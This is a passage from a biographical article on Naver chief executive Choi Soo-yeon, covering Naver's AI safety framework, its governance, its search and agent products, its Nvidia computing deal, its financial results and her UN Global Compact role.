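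The new version fits Naver's business better, since most people use its AI in search or shopping, and Naver now plans for services that combine its own models with outside ones. But it omits loss of control, the three-month assessments, the sixfold trigger and the explicit instruction not to deploy the riskiest systems. Naver calls the 2024 text a "Beta" and has not said whether the old assessments continue. If they have stopped, its published policy is now further from what it signed in Seoul than the 2024 text was.

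Choi's place in this system is uncertain. The Future AI Center appears to have reported directly to her when Naver created it in January 2024, but the framework does not mention the chief executive. The AI Safety Center, founded in March 2026, is part of the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer's organisation. The board, of which Choi is a member, still makes the final decisions.

Choi has made few statements on AI safety. According to Naver, when Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, asked in May 2024 how the company approached it, Choi mentioned its 2021 ethics principles and its "Red Team", which attacks a model to find its faults. A day later Lee, rather than Choi, spoke for the company at the leaders' session of the Seoul summit, where he warned that single answers from AI could narrow children's view of history. Choi's fullest remark came with the framework that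 June, when Naver quoted her as saying HyperCLOVA X had proved that local understanding and cultural and geopolitical contexts "not only influence AI's performance but also its safety".

This treats safety mainly as cultural fit, which matters when a model answers questions about Korean history or religion but does little to stop someone from using it to make a weapon. At the Paris summit in February 2025, she shared a session with Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and spoke about diversity, creators and shopping. Naver's summary of the talk does not mention severe risks, and none of her public statements from these years discusses loss of human control, the risk that Naver's own framework had put first.

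## Second term and her responsibility for AI, 2025–2026

### The founder's return and the division of work

On 26 March 2025 shareholders re-elected Choi for three more years. They also returned Lee Hae-jin to the board after seven years away, and the directors made him chairman in place of Byun Dae-gyu. Lee gave up his post as Global Investment Officer. His return revived doubts, first raised in 2021, about how far a chief executive could act independently of him.

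Naver's board approves large investments and appoints the chief executive, who runs the company. Lee's role as chair goes beyond leading occasional meetings. Jeong reports that Naver's half-year filing for 2026 lists his salary for the six months as 770 million won and Choi's as 550 million, though her total pay was higher because of bonuses and shares. The board's account of their work gives Lee responsibility for direction and Choi for execution. It attributed Lee's bonus to the year's financial results, better governance and his part in setting long-term direction. It credited Choi with building AI into Naver's services early enough to help the business, expanding abroad, investing in future fields and reorganising the company.

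The filing, company statements and earnings calls suggest this division of the AI work:

| Person | Post | Part in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choi Soo-yeon | Chief executive | AI in products; strategy and contracts as presented to investors |
| Lee Hae-jin | Board chairman | Long-term direction; relations with Nvidia and other partners |
| Kim Yu-won | Head of Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X, business customers and AI data centres |
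| Kim Beom-jun | Chief operating officer | Running services; technology strategy |
| Kim Kwang-hyun | Chief data and content officer | Data and content, after years in charge of search |
| Kim Hee-cheol | Chief financial officer | Cost, capacity and contract figures |

The roles of Naver's top executives overlap. Kim Yu-won presented the plan for a "global AI factory" to Nvidia's cloud partners in early June 2026, and on 8 June Lee and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced the partnership at Naver's headquarters, according to Naver. Choi and Lee both visited Nvidia's offices in California on 24 July, and two weeks later Choi explained the deal to investors. Lee's part in the announcement suggests that he was important to the relationship, but it is unclear from these accounts who negotiated the terms.

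Kim Beom-jun joined Naver in early 2024 after running the company behind Baedal Minjok, South Korea's best-known food delivery app. In November 2026 Naver chose him to head Naver Logics, a new logistics subsidiary, according to Jeong (2026), in *네이버 물류 자회사 '네이버로직스' 설립⋯수장에 김범준 COO 내정*. Naver expects to need about 1 trillion won for delivery infrastructure by 2030. Choi wants to use search and order data to predict demand and keep stock closer to buyers.

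### Search, advertising and the agent app

Choi has the clearest responsibility for AI in Naver's products. In April 2026, Naver closed the chatbot CLOVA X and the search service CUE:, both of which she had presented in August 2023, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026) in *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition*. Naver now focuses on search and shopping.

In the same month, Naver began testing AI Tab, which lets people search by conversation and ask follow-up questions. The full version came out in June. Choi told investors on 7 August that AI Tab had passed 10 million monthly users at the start of that month. Naver said the share of users returning each week had more than doubled since the early tests.

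For comparison, Lee Gyu-lee cites an estimate by the data service Mobile Index that ChatGPT's mobile app had 18.76 million monthly users in South Korea in October 2026, up 43.8 per cent in a year. That estimate and AI Tab's total cover different months and use different methods. AI Tab's total also includes people who came to Naver for an ordinary search and tried the new tab, whereas ChatGPT users have to open a separate app. Even so, AI Tab's 10 million users within four months of its first test is far better than any result Naver reported for CLOVA X, and it supports Choi's decision to build AI into existing services.

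AI Briefing, Naver's search summary, has started to earn money from advertisements, which the company formally launched at the end of July. According to Lee Gyu-lee, Naver said that advertisers paid 30 per cent more per click than for conventional search advertisements, that users clicked over 30 per cent more often, and that more than three times as many clicks led to a purchase. If those figures hold, an advertiser's cost per sale is less than half that of conventional search advertisements.

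The early results call for some caution because Naver published them about a week after the formal launch, so they must come largely from trials. The first advertisements may also have appeared beside searches by people who were already close to buying. Choi said the new format would add advertising space instead of replacing the old. But a user who gets an answer from the summary has less reason to look at the results underneath, so her claim will be hard to judge until Naver has run both formats side by side for longer. Fortune reports that AI accounted for more than half of the growth in Naver's advertising revenue in the first quarter of 2026, before these advertisements formally began.

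In July, Naver also released an AI shopping agent that searches for products, compares them and helps with the purchase, and on 17 September it added an agent to Naver Map that recommends places and guides users through booking (Yoon, 2026, *네이버지도, 대화형 AI ‘플레이스 에이전트’ 출시…예약까지 한 번에*).

The larger project is a personal agent that works across all of these services. Choi said it would anticipate what users need and take over tedious tasks. On the earnings call of 12 November, she promised that Naver would release it as an app before the end of 2026. *네이버·카카오도 전열 정비⋯AI 비서 주도권 경쟁 격화* (Jeong, 2026) reports that the app had not appeared by 6 December and that it will be separate from Naver's main app.

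The agent will reach Naver's shopping, maps and booking services through the company's own programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another. Without this access, an agent has to use a website as a person would, reading the page and pressing buttons, which is slower and fails when the page changes. Yoo (2026) reports in *네이버·카카오 AI 에이전트 내달 출격···피클과 다른 '실행 방식' 승부* that the South Korean start-up Pickle works on outside platforms in this way and has run into disputes over security and permission. Yoo expects Naver to rely on its own services and on agreements with partner companies.

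Accounts differ on whether the first version of Naver's AI agent app will work outside Naver. Edaily's *네이버, 개인형 AI 에이전트 앱 연내 출시…외부 사이트 작업 수행* (2026) describes an app designed to carry out tasks on outside websites too. In Jeong (2026), *네이버 "2조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯물류 자회사 설립, 배송 경쟁력 강화"*, Choi says Naver will pursue links with outside services later. An agent confined to Naver could compare prices only among the shops that sell there.

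Choi gave unusually specific answers about safeguards. Users will decide on payments and final bookings, and the agent will ask for confirmation before it sends an email or adds a calendar entry. Naver will keep each user's data in a separate, encrypted space. According to Park (2026), in *네이버, ‘실행’하는 AI 에이전트로 승부수…AI 팩토리 수익화 속도*, she said Naver would combine its own models with outside ones but use its own for the conversation. The practical limits on what the agent may do without consent go further than her earlier remarks on safety, which dealt mostly with culture. How well they work will depend on details that Naver has yet to publish, such as how clearly the app describes an action before the user approves it.

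She expects people to choose an agent based on trust, and counts Naver's long record in payments and its own data centres as advantages. Naver's rivals have a head start. OpenAI has extended its assistant, Dots, to subscribers paying 29,000 won a month and works with Korean retailers such as Olive Young and Musinsa. Google offers similar functions, and Jeong reports that observers expect Meta to bring its agent, Muse, to South Korea soon. Choi has raised the possibility of taking Naver's app to Japan, the United States and Europe, but it first has to win over South Korean users, who can already choose among several other agents.

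### The government's model programme

Naver's reputation as a developer of AI models suffered early in 2026. In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry had picked five teams to develop Korean foundation models, the large general models that companies use to build chatbots and other services. The ministry gave the teams access to computing power and planned to eliminate some at regular reviews. Naver Cloud led one of the five teams and seemed likely to win because Naver had been advocating sovereign AI for longer than most of its competitors.

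The ministry dropped Naver Cloud at the first review in January 2026, along with NC AI, a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft. Naver's combined score from benchmarks, experts and users placed it among the best four, but it failed on independence because the ministry required teams to train their models' weights themselves. Naver's model processed images with an encoder, which converts a picture into numbers a language model can work with, and Naver had taken the encoder's trained weights from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba.

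Naver replied that the encoder was a replaceable part chosen for compatibility with other systems, and that the company had developed the core of the model itself. This was a reasonable engineering defence, since developers often reuse published components, but it was weaker in a competition meant to find out what Korean companies could build without foreign models. Naver accepted the decision and did not compete for the extra place that the ministry then opened.

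Kim Yu-won's subsidiary was responsible for the entry, but the result also mattered for Choi's strategy. In December 2025, a month before the review, Naver's *CEO Choi Soo-yeon named to Fortune and Forbes' "Most Powerful Women 2025"* (2025) had defined the company's sovereign AI strategy as building very large models "using its proprietary technologies" while respecting each country's laws and control of its data. The agent app combines Naver's models with other companies' models, so it fits the part about laws and data better than the part about proprietary technologies. Most customers probably won't mind, but a government that wants a model without foreign components might, and it could now turn to a company that had passed the ministry's test.

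### Selling computing power

Naver's other AI business depends less on the quality of its models. In the AI factory project, it will fill data centres with Nvidia's processors and sell the computing power to other companies. Nvidia supplies the technology, and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager that invests in infrastructure and property, contributes capital.

Data centre operators measure size by electrical power, because power limits how many processors a site can run. Naver plans to start with 55 megawatts in the first half of 2027, then reach 100 by the end of that year and 200 in 2028. It eventually plans to build 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) but has given no date for that. Revenue should begin with the first 55 megawatts.

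Nvidia also bought roughly $1 billion of newly issued Naver shares in October 2026 and is now the third-largest shareholder, with 4.3 per cent, according to Jun (2026) in *Naver shares slide on weak earnings, Nvidia leadership uncertainty*. Choi had told investors in August that the purchase was Nvidia's first of this kind in Asia and meant the two companies would share the risks of the business.

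The purchase gives Nvidia an interest in Naver's success, but it also deepens Naver's reliance on Nvidia, which had worried Choi in 2024. She discussed cooperation with Lisa Su, chief executive of Nvidia's rival AMD, when Su visited Naver in March 2026, but Naver chose Nvidia for the AI factory. Huang resigned from Nvidia soon after the share purchase. Jun writes that existing agreements need not change, though the new management's priorities could affect Naver's access to next-generation processors and technical support.

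Choi announced the first large customer on 12 November, an American company that specialises in inference, the running of trained models for users. The contract is worth about 2 trillion won. Kim Hee-cheol, the finance chief, said the contract covers about 20 megawatts and Naver was in talks with more than ten other companies. At that price, 200 megawatts would bring in contracts worth about 20 trillion won, well above Naver's current annual revenue. But Naver has not said how many years the contract runs, so neither the annual income from it nor the profit after paying for processors, power and buildings is known.

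Choi said that Naver had already secured customers for its "initial" capacity in 2027, but she did not say how much of the 55 megawatts that includes. While describing preparations for future demand, she also said that the data centre capacity under contract exceeded the target for 2028. She was referring to the supply of sites where Naver can install equipment, not to sales. The 20 megawatts sold to the American company are a little over a third of the first stage and a tenth of the 2028 target.

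Choi defends the investment by arguing that demand for computing will keep rising as industries adopt AI and agents do more work. She also argued in August that cheaper computing increases total demand, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. She may well be right, but Naver could still earn a poor return if its prices fall faster than its costs. Nam Hyo-ji, an analyst at SK Securities quoted by Jun, thinks the terms on which Naver buys its processors will be crucial. She expects set-up costs to hold down profits at first and margins to improve as the company fills more of its space. Choi says she wants long contracts with large customers for stability and a wider group of fast-growing AI companies for higher profits, so that Naver does not rely on any one buyer.

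Lee and Huang's partnership was meant to serve governments and companies in Europe and the Middle East that want AI under their own control, but the first announced buyer is an American firm that needs processors. This differs from the business Choi described on Jeju in 2024.

### Results, costs and pay

Naver had its best year yet in 2025. Fortune puts revenue growth at 12.1 per cent, and operating profit was about 18 per cent of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 10.7 per cent from a year earlier to 3.47 trillion won, but operating profit fell 20.9 per cent to 451.3 billion won, below the roughly 493 billion analysts had expected. Profit fell because costs rose by about 454 billion won while revenue rose by only about 336 billion.

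AI explains only part of the increase in costs. Infrastructure costs rose by 29.1 per cent as Naver installed computing equipment for its own use and opened new data centre space, while marketing costs rose by 32.3 per cent because of shopping promotions and the distribution of payment terminals, according to Jeong (2026), in *네이버, 3분기 매출 3조4724억원⋯AI·콘텐츠 투자에 영업익 4513억원*. The AI factory had not yet earned anything. Revenue from the main platform, which includes search advertising and shopping, grew by 7.3 per cent. Revenue from the foreign and enterprise businesses grew by 15.9 per cent, partly because it now included Wallapop, which Naver controls.

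Investors reacted badly, and the shares lost about 11 per cent in two days, closing at 172,900 won on 16 November. They had reached 304,000 won in June, the month of the Nvidia announcement. Wu (2026), in *韓國Naver擁抱AI轉型 營收新高股價卻陷低迷*, puts the price at 329,000 won when Choi took office. Naver has therefore lost nearly half its share price under Choi, although she has raised its revenue every year. Wu contrasts this with the rise under Han Seong-sook, from a low of 106,000 won to a peak of 465,000. The comparison is unfair to Choi, since the price had already dropped a long way from that peak before Han left. The fall since June is harder to explain away, since it came after Choi and her colleagues had told investors about their plans for AI.

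Kim Hee-cheol replied for management on the November call that several costs had come in the same quarter: infrastructure spending that began in 2025, sports rights for the World Cup and the Asian Games, and marketing for shopping and for payments in physical shops. He expected the pressure on margins to ease in the fourth quarter. Ko Jun-hyuk of Shinhan Securities disagreed, because Naver was still spending on infrastructure, promotions and terminals. Lee Hyo-jin of Meritz Securities saw a longer-term danger that these costs would reduce earnings from the established businesses before the new ones contributed much. The sports rights should matter less once the events are over, but the infrastructure and marketing spending is part of Choi's strategy and will continue.

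Choi received 2.667 billion won for the first half of 2026, 4.6 per cent more than a year earlier. More than half of it was a bonus of 1.43 billion won for 2025. In awarding the bonus, the board considered her work on AI, foreign expansion and organisation, as well as the fact that Naver had met its targets of 12 trillion won in revenue and 2.2 trillion won in operating profit.

The other part is stock that Naver grants if she meets certain conditions. The final number of shares can range from zero to twice the target, depending on how Naver's share price performs against the other companies in the KOSPI 200, an index of large South Korean companies. Jeong says such stock makes up more than 35 per cent of Choi's pay overall, and gives the half-year grant as 655 shares at 201,500 won. Those shares would be worth only 132 million won, but the other items leave about 655 million won unaccounted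 for, so 655 is probably the grant's value in millions of won, not the number of shares.

Her bonus therefore depends on growth and profit, and she gains from the stock only if investors value that growth more highly than other companies'. If the board sets the 2026 bonus on the same basis, the weak third quarter will count against her too.

### Public statements and the UN board

On 31 October 2026, Choi discussed industrial AI with Roland Busch, chief executive of the German engineering company Siemens, at a German business conference in Seoul. She said that AI would reach its tipping point in industry when even small companies could use it easily. In her view, the gains of individual companies will not raise the productivity of a whole industry unless smaller firms and suppliers adopt AI. Park (2026) reports the conversation, based on Naver's account, in *네이버 최수연 "中企까지 AI 활용할 때 산업 티핑포인트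 올 것"*.

The argument suits Naver, which earns much of its money from small merchants and is developing AI tools for shops and restaurants. It still has some merit, because a large manufacturer gains little from better planning if its suppliers cannot keep up.

Choi also said that the people who check and judge AI's results become more important as it takes on more tasks. The confirmation steps in the agent app apply this idea to consumers. However, a small firm that adopts AI because it is short of staff may have nobody to spare for checking. Choi proposed measuring success by whether AI had solved a real problem at work and whether people had used the time it saved for something more valuable.

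In September 2025, UN secretary-general António Guterres also appointed Choi to the board of the UN Global Compact for three years, making her its first Korean member in 17 years. According to the Global Compact, the board advises on strategy and policy, and its members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. Naver described the appointment as recognition of her "leadership in global AI governance". The Global Compact was more modest, citing her experience in corporate governance, responsible technology and international business.

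At a UN Global Compact board meeting in New York on 19 September 2026, Choi proposed that the organisation use digital and AI tools to help its national networks work together. Park (2026) reports in *네이버 최수연, UN글로벌콤팩트 이사회 참석* that her examples were Naver Works, Naver's office software, and Papago Plus, its translation service. An organisation with some 70 national networks has an obvious need for translation. But both products belong to the company Choi runs, which is awkward because she holds her board seat in a personal capacity. The two sides have yet to agree on the form or start date of any cooperation.
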